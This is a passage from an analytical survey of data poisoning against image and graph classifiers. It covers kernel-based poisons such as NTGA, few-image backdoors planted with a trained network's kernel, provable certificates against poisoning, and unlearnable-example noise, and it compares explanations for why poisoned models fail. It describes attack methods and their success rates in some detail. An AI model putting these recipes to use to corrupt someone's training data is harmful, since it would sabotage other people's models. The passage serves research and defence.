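Protecting a model from poisoning doesn't necessarily protect it from evasion. Tsilivis and Kempe attacked networks trained only on clean data, and the networks' accuracy on perturbed test pictures still fell to 0%. A company that checks the origin of every training picture can rule out a generalisation attack and remain just as open to evasion.

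Robustness to evasion also does not guarantee protection against a poisoner who expects it. A model's robustness covers input perturbations up to some budget, with the parameters fixed, whereas a poisoner influences which parameters training produces. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, by Tao, Feng and colleagues, describes a threat to adversarial training that comes from the training data.

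A trainer also can't simply discard the fragile features. Tsilivis and Kempe built kernel classifiers from only the original kernel's most robust features. This gave some robustness for cars and planes, but on the ten MNIST digits they couldn't get useful accuracy without losing robustness again. They conclude that an ordinary model's robust features are probably not enough for robust classification, and that the training data must also change, as in adversarial training.

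## Where the kernel is a good stand-in for a real network and where it is not

NTGA computes its poison with the kernel of an infinitely wide network, yet the poison works on ordinary networks. In a backdoor attack, the same kind of kernel was barely better than using none, while a kernel computed from a trained network did much better.

### Backdoors designed with a trained network's kernel

Hayase and Oh wanted to plant a backdoor with as few poisoned images as possible. In their main experiment, the trigger is a pattern of faint vertical stripes, and the poisoned network should label any striped truck as a deer. The usual method is to put stripes on randomly chosen images of trucks, label them "deer" and add them to the training set.

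Hayase and Oh optimise the added pictures instead. They take the prediction formula for infinitely long training, K_mn K_nn⁻¹ Y, and minimise its squared error on held-out clean pictures, with their correct labels as targets, and held-out striped pictures, with "deer" as the target. Unlike NTGA, this attack gives the poisoned pictures wrong labels and does not limit the changes made to them.

The poisoner also uses a different kernel, the network's empirical NTK, which is computed at the weights reached by training on clean data until the loss stops falling. To choose starting pictures, the poisoner puts the trigger on every candidate, picks the one that lowers the kernel's loss most, and repeats the search for the next.

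The target was a WideResNet, a convolutional network with about 10 million parameters, which learned to tell trucks from deer in CIFAR-10. The success rate is the share of striped test trucks that it labelled as deer. With ten poisoned pictures, the results were as follows:

| How the poisoner made the ten pictures | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained network's kernel | 72.1 |
| Infinite-width kernel | 23.1 |
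| Same network's kernel at random initialisation | 11.3 |
| Trained kernel, starting from random noise | 12.0 |
| Trained kernel, chosen starting pictures left as they were | 16.2 |
| Random trucks with stripes, no kernel | 21.3 |

Poison made with the second or third kernel worked well on the kernel model it was designed for but failed on the real network. The optimisation had therefore succeeded, and the poison failed because these kernels approximate the real network poorly.

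Training seems to matter more than width here. The kernel at random initialisation differs from the trained one only in the network's weights, not its architecture. When Hayase and Oh computed the kernel at different points in training, the success rate jumped after a single pass through the data and kept rising until the network converged. The ablation covers only one network, one pair of classes and one trigger, but the 49-point gap between the trained kernel and the infinite-width one is hard to attribute to chance.

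Even the trained kernel is a poor guide when there are very few poisoned pictures:

| Poisoned pictures | Success on the kernel model (%) | Success on the real network (%) | Random trucks with stripes, real network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2 | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 92.8 | 35.2 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 95.2 | 72.1 | 21.3 |
| 30 | 96.4 | 90.7 | 49.6 |

The poisoner needed about 300 random truck pictures to match the 90.7% that 30 optimised ones achieved. The attack was weaker when the trigger was instead a small checkered patch, with 30 optimised pictures reaching 65.5%, compared with 20.6% for random ones.

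### How one poisoned picture changes a prediction

The closed form also shows what makes a poisoned picture effective. Suppose the poisoner adds one picture x_p with label y_p to a clean training set X, and f is the model trained on the clean set alone. Hayase and Oh derive the resulting change in the output for a test picture x_a. In the notation used so far, it is

change in f(x_a) = [r(x_p, x_a) / r(x_p, x_p)] × (y_p − f(x_p))

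where r(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − k(x, X) K_nn⁻¹ k(X, x′).

The quantity r is the similarity between two pictures that remains after subtracting what the clean training pictures account for. The last factor is the clean model's error on the poisoned picture. If trucks have the label −1 and deer +1, a very faintly striped truck labelled "deer" gives an error of about 2.

Fainter stripes on the training picture make the attack stronger. To a first approximation, the numerator r(x_p, x_a) shrinks in proportion to the strength of the stripes on x_p, but the denominator r(x_p, x_p) shrinks with the square of that strength. If the training stripes have the same effect on the network's gradients as the test stripes, the ratio is 1 and the output moves from −1 to +1. At half strength the ratio is 2, which leaves a margin for test pictures where the stripes have a somewhat different effect. As this predicts,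 the optimiser made the stripes fainter when it had fewer pictures to work with.

The formula puts no limit on this advantage because it assumes that the model fits every training picture exactly. A truck and a nearly identical truck labelled "deer" differ along a pattern with a tiny eigenvalue, and a network learns such patterns last. Early stopping would therefore probably weaken this kind of poison.

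Hayase and Oh found the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), harder to poison than the NTK. The Laplace kernel falls towards zero as two pictures move apart. They attacked both kernel models directly, starting from random pictures. One poisoned picture gave a success rate of 100% on the NTK model, measured on the pictures used for the optimisation, while ten gave only 11% on the Laplace model. Clean accuracy was 93% for both.

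Hayase and Oh's explanation is that under the NTK a training point influences predictions even far away from it. They illustrate this with a made-up dataset of 402 clean points along two parallel lines, one for each class, plus a single poisoned point. The poisoned point let the trigger change the NTK's prediction all along the line, but the Laplace kernel's prediction changed at only one point. Other researchers had shown that the NTK of a fully connected network is equivalent to a Laplace kernel when inputs have equal length, so the contrast depends on inputs having different lengths. Hayase and Oh only conjecture that the explanation also applies to real networks.

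### Why an infinite-width kernel was enough for NTGA

Hapuarachchi and Xiong suggest that using NTKs may explain why both NTGA and the evasion attack of Tsilivis and Kempe transfer well between models. They call these the only two attacks based on the NTK, which overlooks the backdoor work. In the backdoor ablation, poison made with an infinite-width kernel transferred badly, which counts against their suggestion. The difference between that kernel and a real network must matter less for NTGA's task. The explanations that follow are inferences, because nobody has run NTGA with a trained network's kernel for comparison.

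The most obvious difference is the amount of poison. NTGA alters all 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, while the backdoor attack adds ten. When every picture is perturbed, the attack can still work even if many of the perturbations are badly chosen. The second table above fits this explanation, since the gap between the kernel model and the real network shrank from 74 points to 6 as the number of poisoned pictures rose from one to 30.

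NTGA also has an easier aim than a backdoor attack, which has to make the network give one particular label in response to one particular trigger and leave its other predictions unchanged. Almost any mistakes on clean test data will do for NTGA, so a kernel that gets the details of the trained network wrong may still help find a harmful change to the training data.

The kernel may only need to find a pattern that is easy to learn. Hapuarachchi and Xiong fitted logistic regression, a linear classifier, to several versions of CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on the training pictures was 48.04% for the clean version and 99.79% for the version altered by NTGA. If a linear model can predict the labels from the altered pictures, almost any network can probably do so too, whatever its kernel.

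This doesn't show that the easy pattern is what makes NTGA work, because poison can evidently do similar damage without a pattern that a linear model can learn. The linear classifier scored 48.75% on autoregressive noise, another kind of poison, which is about the same as on clean data. In a separate test by Hapuarachchi and Xiong, a ResNet-50 trained on data with autoregressive noise reached a clean test accuracy of 57.95%, close to the 55.32% it reached when trained on NTGA data.

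Timing may also matter. Against ResNet-18, NTGA worked best when the poisoner aimed at the first few training steps, before the network's kernel has changed much, whereas the backdoor formula assumes training to the end. But against fully connected networks, NTGA worked best when its stopping time was long, so timing can be only part of the explanation.

### Proving that poison cannot work

A successful attack shows that one set of changes does harm. A certificate proves that no changes within a given budget can alter a model's prediction for a given input. Gradient ascent can't provide a certificate, because it may miss a more harmful set of changes. A certificate requires an exact solution to the two-level problem, or at least a reliable bound on it.

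For wide networks, the kernel supplies this through the support vector machine. Chen and others proved in 2021 that an infinitely wide network trained with the soft-margin loss makes the same predictions as an SVM that uses the network's NTK as its kernel. The soft-margin loss charges C × max(0, 1 − y f(x)) for each training example, where y is +1 or −1, and adds a penalty on large weights in the last layer. The trained SVM gives every training example a weight α_i between 0 and C, and classifies x by the sign of

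Σ y_i α_i k(x, x_i)

Training an SVM is a convex problem, so an attacker can use the KKT conditions in place of the training run, as Biggio and colleagues did.

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, used this to certify predictions against clean-label changes to the training inputs. They proceed in four steps:

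1. Multiply the output for the test input by its sign under clean training, which makes it positive. Then look for the lowest value it can take over all permitted changes to the training inputs, with the weights α that training would produce. If the lowest value is above zero, no permitted poison can change the prediction.
2. Replace the training run with the KKT conditions, which have the same solutions.
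3. Express the either-or parts of those conditions with yes-or-no variables. For example, an SVM's weight α_i can be positive only if a certain other quantity is zero.
4. Calculate a lower and an upper bound for each kernel value under the permitted changes, and let the value vary freely in between. This turns the remaining products of unknowns into linear constraints.

The result is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers can find a provably optimal solution. Step 4 lets the solver combine kernel values that no single set of altered inputs could produce, so some robust predictions go uncertified. When Gosch and colleagues compared the certificate with an actual attack on the SVM, the two nearly agreed for small budgets but differed more for larger ones.

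The program has two yes-or-no variables for each labelled training example, and the time needed to solve it can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Gosch and colleagues therefore worked with graphs in which only a few items have labels, such as collections of papers linked by citations. A graph neural network classifies each item from its own features and those of its neighbours. One of their datasets, Cora-MLb, contains the two largest classes of a citation graph, with ten labelled papers per class and 1,215 unlabelled ones.

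On this graph and a similar one made from Wikipedia articles, they could certify some predictions even when the poisoner could alter every labelled item. The graph networks also had higher certified accuracy than a network that ignored the links. With two classes, certifying one prediction took between a few seconds and a minute. For the full citation graph, with seven classes and 20 labelled papers in each, it took up to ten hours.

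### Flipped labels

A poisoner who only flips labels doesn't change the inputs, so the kernel values stay fixed and step 4 needs no bounds. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) represents the flipped labels as yes-or-no variables. Each remaining product multiplies one of these variables by a bounded number, so linear constraints can express it exactly. This makes the program's answer exact for the SVM, so if it doesn't certify a prediction, some permitted set of flips changes that prediction.

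On Cora-MLb, with 5% of the labels flipped (one of 20), Sabanayagam and colleagues certified 79.1% of predictions as both correct and robust for the best graph network, compared with 52.8% for GraphSAGE, another graph network, and 22.7% for a network that ignored the links. With four labels flipped, they could not certify any predictions for any of the networks.

Those figures exaggerate what a poisoner can do to the model as a whole, because they allow a different set of flips for each test item. A real poisoner has to choose one set for all of them, as in a generalisation attack. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore also calculated how many of 50 test predictions could change together. For a standard graph convolutional network on Cora-MLb, 86.4% of predictions were guaranteed not to change after one flip, 55.6% after two and 46.8% after three. After four flips, the figure was still above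 40% for every network they plotted.

Further flips then had surprisingly little effect. For two of the networks, going from one flip to two caused a drop of more than 25 points, while going from four to five caused a drop of 0.8. Sabanayagam and colleagues found this plateau on several graphs and in most architectures, and they don't know the cause.

The program finds the worst permitted label flips, so an attacker can also use it. In the Karate Club network, a small friendship network, flipping one label chosen this way cut a graph network's accuracy by 50%.

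Sabanayagam and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Lingam and others that uses the kernel to attack labels without solving the problem exactly. It replaces the graph network with its NTK and replaces training with kernel regression, then searches for harmful label flips. On a smaller version of the citation graph, one flip lowered a graph convolutional network's accuracy by more than 17%. There are so few labels that each one is important, which helps to explain the large drop.

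### From a few hundred labels to CIFAR-10

The exact program handles only a few hundred labelled examples. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, got round this by choosing a very small C, which means strong regularisation. If

C × Σ_j |k(x_i, x_j)| ≤ 1 for every training example i,

then the SVM's training objective improves, or at least gets no worse, as any weight α_i rises. Every weight therefore ends up at its maximum, C, whatever the labels are. The constant drops out of the prediction, which becomes the sign of

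Σ y_i k(x, x_i)

The prediction is now a sum of the training labels, each weighted by its example's similarity to the test input. Apart from a constant, the same formula describes a wide network's predictions at the very start of training, and NTGA uses it when its stopping time is small.

We can now find the worst flips by sorting the training examples by their contribution to the correct answer. Suppose four examples contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1, a total of 10. Flipping the largest lowers the total to 2, and also flipping the next lowers it to −4. The prediction stays correct after any single flip, but some pairs of flips make it wrong.

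With this shortcut, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified some correct predictions on CIFAR-10 even when the poisoner could flip up to 1,000 training labels, or 2% of the total. An earlier method, which combines the votes of many separately trained models, certified none beyond 500 flips.

But the classifier they certified is much simpler than the networks in the NTGA experiments. Its inputs are features from SimCLR, a method that learns from images without labels, and the proof applies only if nobody has tampered with those images. The network on top is infinitely wide, with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, so its NTK is essentially the ordinary inner product of its inputs. In effect, the result covers a strongly regularised linear classifier on trusted features.

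Network width is a problem for all the kernel certificates. If a network's narrowest layer has h units, the gap between its output and the SVM's is, with high probability, at most of the order of ln h/√h. Widening the layers from 1,000 units to 100,000 makes this bound only about six times smaller. Gosch and colleagues and Sabanayagam and colleagues ran all their experiments in the infinite-width limit, by training SVMs.

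An inaccurate kernel is a bigger problem for a certificate than for an attack. A poisoner can test an attack by training a real network on the poisoned data, but nobody can test a certificate that way because it covers every possible poison. The infinite-width kernel predicted the behaviour of a real WideResNet badly in the backdoor experiment, so a proof about the infinite network is weak evidence of how an ordinary one would behave. For networks of ordinary width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used a method they describe as much looser, which bounds the parameters during training.

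### What the kernel leaves out

A fixed kernel can't represent how a network's features change as it learns, and the backdoor ablation gives an idea of how much this can weaken an attack. Computing the kernel after training restores much of the lost effectiveness. But the trained kernel is also fixed, and it depends on a network that the poisoner has trained on clean data. A poisoner who has to guess the trainer's architecture may benefit less from it.

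The kernel also lacks batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's values by their mean and spread over the current batch. During training, this makes the output for one picture depend on the others in the batch. Hayase and Oh trained their WideResNet without batch normalisation because their kernel software didn't support it. For a generalisation attack this may not matter much, since NTGA's poison worked on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which normally use batch normalisation.

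Many people start training with a network that has already learned from other data. The infinite-width formula cannot account for this because it averages over random starting weights, but an empirical kernel can use the pretrained weights. Hayase and Oh tried their attack on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, with two ImageNet classes. When the network started from random weights, one optimised picture gave a success rate of 100%, though one random picture with the trigger already gave 50%. Pretraining made the network slightly more resistant, but the attack remained strong.

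The evidence on pretraining is thinner for NTGA. The ResNet-50 that reached 55.32% on NTGA's pictures was pretrained, but Hapuarachchi and Xiong did not report the same network trained from scratch, so the result doesn't show how much pretraining helped. DeepConfuse and the error-minimising perturbations of Huang and colleagues lowered its accuracy more, to 40.21% and 30.76%. Hapuarachchi and Xiong also cite a finding that NTGA does not work against SimCLR. The kernel formula predicts how a network fits labels, and SimCLR learns its features without labels.

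Dataset size still limits nearly all these methods. Hayase and Oh name it as the main weakness of theirs, because the computation needed for the kernel prediction grows with the cube of the number of training examples. Their truck-and-deer experiment used about 8,000 pictures, and the optimisation took five to twelve hours on four A100 graphics processors. Mohgaonkar and colleagues could handle all of CIFAR-10 only because a small C removes the table of similarities between training pictures from the calculation. Kernel regression still needs that table, and when they certified a single kernel regression model, they used only handwritten 1s and 7s.

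## Attacks without kernels and why the poisoned models fail

An NTGA poisoner looks for perturbations that raise the loss on clean pictures. Huang and colleagues leave clean pictures out of the calculation and try to make the training pictures easier to fit. Their error-minimising noise solves

choose θ and P together to minimise L_train(θ, P), with every entry of P between −ε and ε

The reasoning is that when the loss on a picture is close to zero, so is its gradient, and the picture hardly changes the network's parameters. If faint noise brings the loss down before the network has learned to recognise ships or birds, the network will learn little more from the photographs.

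The poisoner alternates between the two unknowns:

1. Start with a surrogate ResNet-18 with random parameters and train it for a few steps on the perturbed pictures.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and change each picture's noise by several small PGD steps that lower the loss, clipping to the budget each time.
3. Go back to step 1, and stop once the surrogate's error rate on the perturbed pictures falls below a chosen threshold.

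Step 2 works like an evasion attack, except that it chooses noise to lower the model's loss instead of raising it. Huang and colleagues keep the training in step 1 short. A surrogate trained for longer would probably learn to recognise the photographs themselves, leaving little loss for the noise to remove.

This problem is much easier than the original two-level one, where the poisoner needed dθ*/dP, the response of training to the data. Here the full derivative of the objective with respect to P is

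∂L_train/∂P + (∂L_train/∂θ*) (dθ*/dP)

Training minimises the same loss, so ∂L_train/∂θ* is zero at the trained parameters and the term that is slow to compute drops out. For a partly trained surrogate, the gradient is only approximately zero. Liu and colleagues timed the attack on CIFAR-10 at under half an hour, compared with about five hours for NTGA.

The poisoner can compute separate noise for each picture or one pattern for each class. Class patterns usually do more damage. They reduced ResNet-18's clean test accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 3.95%, compared with 14.81% for separate noise. But they are easier to remove, because a trainer who obtains the noise from one leaked picture can subtract it from every other picture in the class (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*).

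Class patterns can have some effect without being optimised. Huang and colleagues gave each class a random pattern, which stopped ResNet-18 from generalising later in training. A trainer could avoid the damage by stopping after about 15 passes through the data, whereas error-minimising noise kept accuracy low throughout training.

*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reports that adversarial training still learns from pictures poisoned with this noise, because small further changes to them can raise the loss again. It proposes robust error-minimising noise, which minimises the loss that remains after the worst such change. This adds a third level to the optimisation, and Liu and colleagues needed about 15 hours to make the noise for CIFAR-10.

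### Noise made without a surrogate

Yu and colleagues make synthetic noise without training any model. They assign each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube, draw random points around that corner, and enlarge each point into a coarse pattern the size of a picture. Pictures in the same class therefore receive similar but not identical patterns. An extra processing step keeps the noise effective when the trainer crops or flips the pictures. Liu and colleagues timed the method at 2.5 seconds for CIFAR-10.

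In autoregressive noise, introduced by Sandoval-Segura and others in 2022, each value is a weighted sum of neighbouring values already set. Each class has its own weights, so two pictures in the same class can have quite different noise with the same local texture, which convolutional layers pick up easily. The One-Pixel Shortcut changes a single pixel in each picture, using the same pixel for the whole class.

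These methods don't all limit the changes to a picture in the same way. For synthetic and autoregressive noise, the squares of all the changes must usually add up to at most 1. If the changes are spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture, each value can change by about 4.6/255, but some can change by more than 8/255 if others change by less.

### A linear surrogate

Liu and colleagues use a surrogate, but the simplest one possible. Their method, Perturbation-Induced Linearization (PIL), begins by training a linear classifier f_lin on the clean pictures. For each picture x with label y, the poisoner then looks for a perturbation δ within the budget that minimises

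0.9 × [cross-entropy of f_lin(δ) with label y] + 0.1 × [divergence of f_lin(x − δ) from equal probabilities]

and publishes x − δ. The first term makes δ look like class y to the linear classifier. The second removes what the classifier could learn from the photograph. Because f_lin is linear, f_lin(x − δ) = f_lin(x) − f_lin(δ), so subtracting δ takes away evidence for the correct class. In effect this is an evasion attack on a linear model. A network trained on the result has to learn that the label "ship" goes with the negative of a ship-like pattern.

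The procedure takes 40.53 seconds for CIFAR-10. ResNet-18's clean test accuracy fell from 92.11% to 12.77%, and four other networks ended up between 14.05% and 20.32%. On 100 classes of ImageNet, ResNet-18 fell from 66.00% to 2.26%. The initial training on clean pictures strengthens the attack. When the trainer also rotated the pictures, a network reached 27.99% without this initial training and 18.15% with it.

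This crude surrogate works surprisingly well against deep networks, which may be because PIL alters every picture. Earlier poisoning attacks that used convex models usually added a few bad examples to clean data.

### Why the rankings disagree

Several groups have compared these methods on CIFAR-10. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, tested eight existing methods and a new one, MI-UE, which reduced ResNet-18's clean test accuracy to 9.95%. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, and Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, tested other methods. This table gives clean test accuracy in per cent, for ResNet-18 trained from scratch in the first four columns and for a pretrained ResNet-50 in the last.

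| Poison | Zhu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Hapuarachchi and Xiong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45 | 91.45 | 94.11 | 93.40 | – |
| Error-minimising | 24.17 | 24.82 | 26.52 | 18.47 | 30.76 |
| Robust error-minimising | 22.94 | 23.24 | 30.26 | 17.25 | 52.88 |
| Error-maximising | 11.21 | 19.11 | 29.85 | – | 76.56 |
| NTGA | 23.11 | 30.22 | – | 11.83 | 55.32 |
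| DeepConfuse | – | – | 18.51 | – | 40.21 |
| Autoregressive | 17.41 | 17.57 | – | 13.91 | 57.95 |
| Synthetic | – | 23.92 | 10.23 | – | 47.30 |
| One-pixel | – | – | 11.98 | – | 32.21 |

Zhu and colleagues tested nine poisons and found that error-minimising noise was the weakest and error-maximising noise the second strongest. Hapuarachchi and Xiong tested eight and found that error-minimising noise was the strongest and error-maximising noise the weakest.

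The last column stands out mainly because of pretraining. Pretraining weakens every one of these poisons that Wang and colleagues tested, at least when the trainer freezes the early layers. The difference between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 can't explain the result, since Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on NTGA's pictures and got 19.01%. But Hapuarachchi and Xiong also trained for only 30 passes through the data, with a small step size and no random crops or flips, while Zhu and colleagues trained for 200 passes. Fewer passes and smaller steps leave a pretrained network closer to where it started.

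The missing crops and flips probably matter for some poisons and not others. When Liu and colleagues left them out, accuracy fell only slightly under NTGA, from 30.22% to 27.60%, but rose from 19.11% to 35.90% under error-maximising noise. Hapuarachchi and Xiong also describe the version of this noise that only raises the loss, rather than the class-targeted one, and that difference might account for more of the 76.56%.

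Even among networks trained from scratch, the ranking of the attacks depends on the network. Zhu and colleagues tested a network with two fully connected layers, which reaches 56.15% accuracy when trained on clean data. Error-maximising and autoregressive noise had practically no effect on it (55.78% and 56.75%), while error-minimising noise reduced its accuracy to 32.50%. Against a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, NTGA reduced accuracy only to 43.55%. A gap of a few points between two methods means little unless the same group ran both with the same training settings, and groups that propose new methods tend to find that their own do well.

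### Shortcuts and linear separability

Huang and colleagues proposed that error-minimising noise works because it leaves the network nothing to learn. This does not easily explain why error-maximising noise, which raises the surrogate's loss, also ruins the trained network. A better explanation would account for both kinds of noise.

Yu and colleagues looked for a property that the different kinds of noise share. They labelled each picture's noise with the picture's class and fitted a linear classifier to the noise alone. It classified 100% of the noise correctly for DeepConfuse, NTGA, error-minimising noise and class-targeted error-maximising noise, and 91.5% for the untargeted version. The same kind of classifier was 49.9% accurate on the clean photographs. The noise was therefore linearly separable by class, or nearly so, which contradicts Huang and colleagues' assumption that separate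 noise for each picture has no explicit correlation with the label.

Yu and colleagues concluded that the noise acts as a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is absent from clean data. The poisoner adds this shortcut deliberately, but networks are also known to use ones that occur naturally, such as recognising cows by the grass around them.

The separability these attacks share might be only a side effect, so Yu and colleagues tested whether it is enough on its own. They made synthetic noise designed only to be easy to classify, and it worked about as well as the optimised attacks. This is evidence that separability causes the attacks to work, and the success of PIL supports the same conclusion.

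It doesn't follow that a poison has to be separable. Zhu and colleagues fitted a linear network to several kinds of noise, and to the poisoned pictures, with these training accuracies in per cent:

| Poison | Noise alone | Poisoned pictures | ResNet-18's clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.99 | 94.45 |
| Error-minimising | 99.32 | 99.37 | 24.17 |
| NTGA | 99.94 | 95.02 | 23.11 |
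| Robust error-minimising | 92.97 | 81.46 | 22.94 |
| Autoregressive | 42.09 | 48.13 | 17.41 |
| Error-maximising | 86.53 | 56.96 | 11.21 |
| MI-UE | 99.89 | 99.91 | 9.95 |

Autoregressive noise is again the counterexample, and here it harmed ResNet-18 more than NTGA did. Across nine poisons, Zhu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.03 between the separability of the noise and the fall in accuracy. This is weaker evidence against a link than it seems, because most of the nine are above 96% separable and their order within that range is close to arbitrary.

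The counterexample shows that poisons don't have to be linearly separable to work, but they may still work by teaching the network a shortcut. When Liu and colleagues repeated their PIL test with autoregressive noise, adding it to clean test pictures at random, the network predicted the noise's label in 99.52% of cases. The network had therefore learned a shortcut, but one that a linear classifier can't detect, because such a classifier gives a fixed weight to each pixel position, while an autoregressive texture is a relation between neighbouring pixels that can occur anywhere. This also explains why the noise fails against a network with two fully connected layers.

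Robust error-minimising noise fits this explanation less well. A linear classifier can separate the noise by class, and the noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to about 23%. But when Liu and colleagues added it to other pictures, the network predicted the class associated with the noise only 17.97% of the time. The network must have relied on the noise in combination with the picture it was made for, or on something else.

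Zhu and colleagues also object that if the poison were a linear shortcut, linear classifiers should be the first to learn it, yet those trained on poisoned pictures still generalise fairly well. With MI-UE, a linear classifier's clean test accuracy fell only from 39.13% to 36.60%. This objection is weaker than it seems, because Zhu and colleagues measured separability without random crops and flips but used them in their ordinary training runs. Moving a picture by a few pixels also moves the noise, so a linear classifier may have lost a shortcut that a convolutional network could still use.

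### What the poisoned networks still learn

*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura and others, 2023) reports that networks trained on poisoned data do learn useful features, although the shortcut explanation suggests that they learn nothing useful from the photographs. If so, low accuracy partly reflects how the final layer uses those features, and a network with 10% accuracy may have learned features for recognising ships that its answers don't reflect.

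Other results are consistent with this. Ye and colleagues found that a small linear classifier trained on poisoned data first moved towards the solution for clean data and only later away from it. They also trained networks on several tasks at once with Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes with tasks such as estimating depth and outlining regions. Error-minimising, one-pixel and autoregressive noise did little harm to these networks. A pattern that reveals a scene's class doesn't help a network estimate the distance to a wall, so the network has to learn from the image itself. This fits the shortcut explanation well, but it also makes the noise less useful to data owners, who can't control which tasks others train for.

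### Mutual information

Zhu and colleagues propose replacing separability with mutual information, a measure of how much one random quantity reveals about another. They split the network into a final linear layer and everything before it, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. Let Z be the features of a clean picture and Z′ those of its poisoned version. Their mutual information is

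I(Z, Z′) = average of log [p(z, z′) / (p(z) p(z′))]

where p stands for probability density. It is zero if the features of the poisoned picture reveal nothing about those of the clean one. The hypothesis is that a poison works by lowering this number, because what the network learns from poisoned pictures then no longer carries over to clean ones.

Mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers, so Zhu and colleagues project the features onto 2,000 random directions, estimate the mutual information along single directions with histograms, and average the results. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the estimate was 0.712 with clean data, 0.675 with random noise, 0.640 with error-minimising noise, 0.613 with NTGA, 0.562 with autoregressive noise and 0.497 with MI-UE. Three other estimators gave different values but a similar pattern.

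Across ten kinds of noise, the rank correlation between the fall in mutual information and the fall in accuracy was 0.78. But the ten include random noise, which is harmless, and MI-UE, which Zhu and colleagues designed to lower mutual information. Without random noise, the correlation is 0.70, compared with 0.03 for separability on the same nine poisons. Without MI-UE as well, it is 0.57 for eight poisons, which could easily be chance. Random noise, though harmless, also lowers mutual information by about half as much as error-minimising noise does.

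The results under adversarial training are a more serious problem. Error-minimising noise lowered mutual information by almost the same amount in ordinary training (0.072) as in adversarial training (0.073), yet accuracy was 24.17% in the first case and 84.57% in the second. Zhu and colleagues describe these results as strongly correlated, which is true of MI-UE but not of this comparison.

They also intervened directly by adding a penalty on estimated mutual information when generating the noise. With the penalty, error-minimising noise reduced ResNet-18's test accuracy to 15.62% instead of 24.17%, and error-maximising noise reduced it to 10.01% instead of 11.21%. This is better evidence of cause than the correlation, though the penalty may well have changed other properties of the noise too. The comparison between the two poisons fits a causal explanation less well. Error-minimising noise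 with the penalty lowered mutual information by 0.179, more than error-maximising noise did without it (0.125), but error-maximising noise still did more damage.

### What the theorems assume

Zhu and colleagues support their hypothesis with a limit on the error that a network trained on poisoned data can make on clean data:

clean error ≤ poisoned error − 4 I(Z, Z′) + 4 H(Y) + ½ D(Z, Z′)

H(Y) is the entropy of the labels, which a clean-label poisoner can't change, and D measures how well a classifier could tell clean features from poisoned ones. The proof needs these assumptions:

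- Within each class, the clean features follow a normal distribution.
- The poisoned features are the clean ones plus a normally distributed shift.
- Averaging a clean and a poisoned picture and then computing features gives at least as much entropy as averaging the two sets of features.
- The shift varies enough: with k features, the determinant of its covariance matrix is at least (2/πe)^k, which corresponds to a typical variance of about 0.23 per feature.

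Even if all of these hold, the theorem gives only an upper limit on the share of wrong answers. Lower mutual information raises that limit but doesn't force the network to make more errors. The limit is also very loose. With ten equally common classes, 4H(Y) is about 9.2, and subtracting four times the estimated 0.71 leaves more than 6, although the share of wrong answers can't exceed 1. This calculation is inexact because the estimate is of a simplified quantity, but it gives little reason to think the theorem constrains real networks.

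A second theorem links mutual information to the spread of the features. It assumes that the poisoned features in each class are close to normally distributed with covariance Σ, and bounds I(Z, Z′) from above by an expression that grows with log det Σ. Reducing the spread of the features within each class should therefore lower mutual information. The expression also contains the entropy of the poisoned features given the clean ones, which Zhu and colleagues treat as constant once the poisoner's method and the training procedure are fixed. But fixing those also fixes Σ, and a poisoner who changes the noise to shrink Σ may change this entropy too.

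MI-UE applies this idea by alternating between training a surrogate and adjusting the noise so that the features of pictures in the same class point in the same direction and those of different classes point in different directions. This took about 3.6 hours for CIFAR-10. Even with a budget of only 4/255, the noise reduced ResNet-18's clean test accuracy to 10.49%. It isn't clear that mutual information is the reason it works. Noise that gathers each class into a tight cluster also makes the classes very easy to tell apart, and a linear classifier fits MI-UE's noise almost perfectly, so the results support the shortcut explanation equally well.

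### Linearisation

Liu and colleagues suggest that poisoning makes a deep network behave more like a linear model, which can't represent the complicated features that recognition requires. They measured linearity indirectly, using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step evasion attack described earlier. FGSM works best when the network is close to linear around the input, so a larger fall in accuracy under this attack should indicate a more linear network.

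A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with half the pictures poisoned by PIL lost 44.4 points of accuracy under an FGSM step of 1/255, while one trained on clean pictures alone lost 28.0. With 90% of the pictures poisoned, the drops were 55.2 points for the poisoned network and 20.2 for the clean one. All eight poisons tested increased the drop at every step size from 1/255 to 8/255.

Vulnerability to FGSM is a doubtful measure of linearity. A network that has learned to classify by faint patterns will also be easy to fool with faint patterns, whether or not it is linear, so the shortcut explanation predicts the same result. The size of the effect also doesn't match the strength of the poison. Self-Ensemble Protection (SEP), which builds its noise from several snapshots of a network in training, was the strongest poison in the comparison and reduced ResNet-18's test accuracy to 8.94%. Yet it had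 the smallest extra fall at a step of 1/255, 9.6 points, compared with 17.5 for NTGA, the weakest poison. Over all eight poisons, the rank correlation between strength and extra fall is about −0.1.

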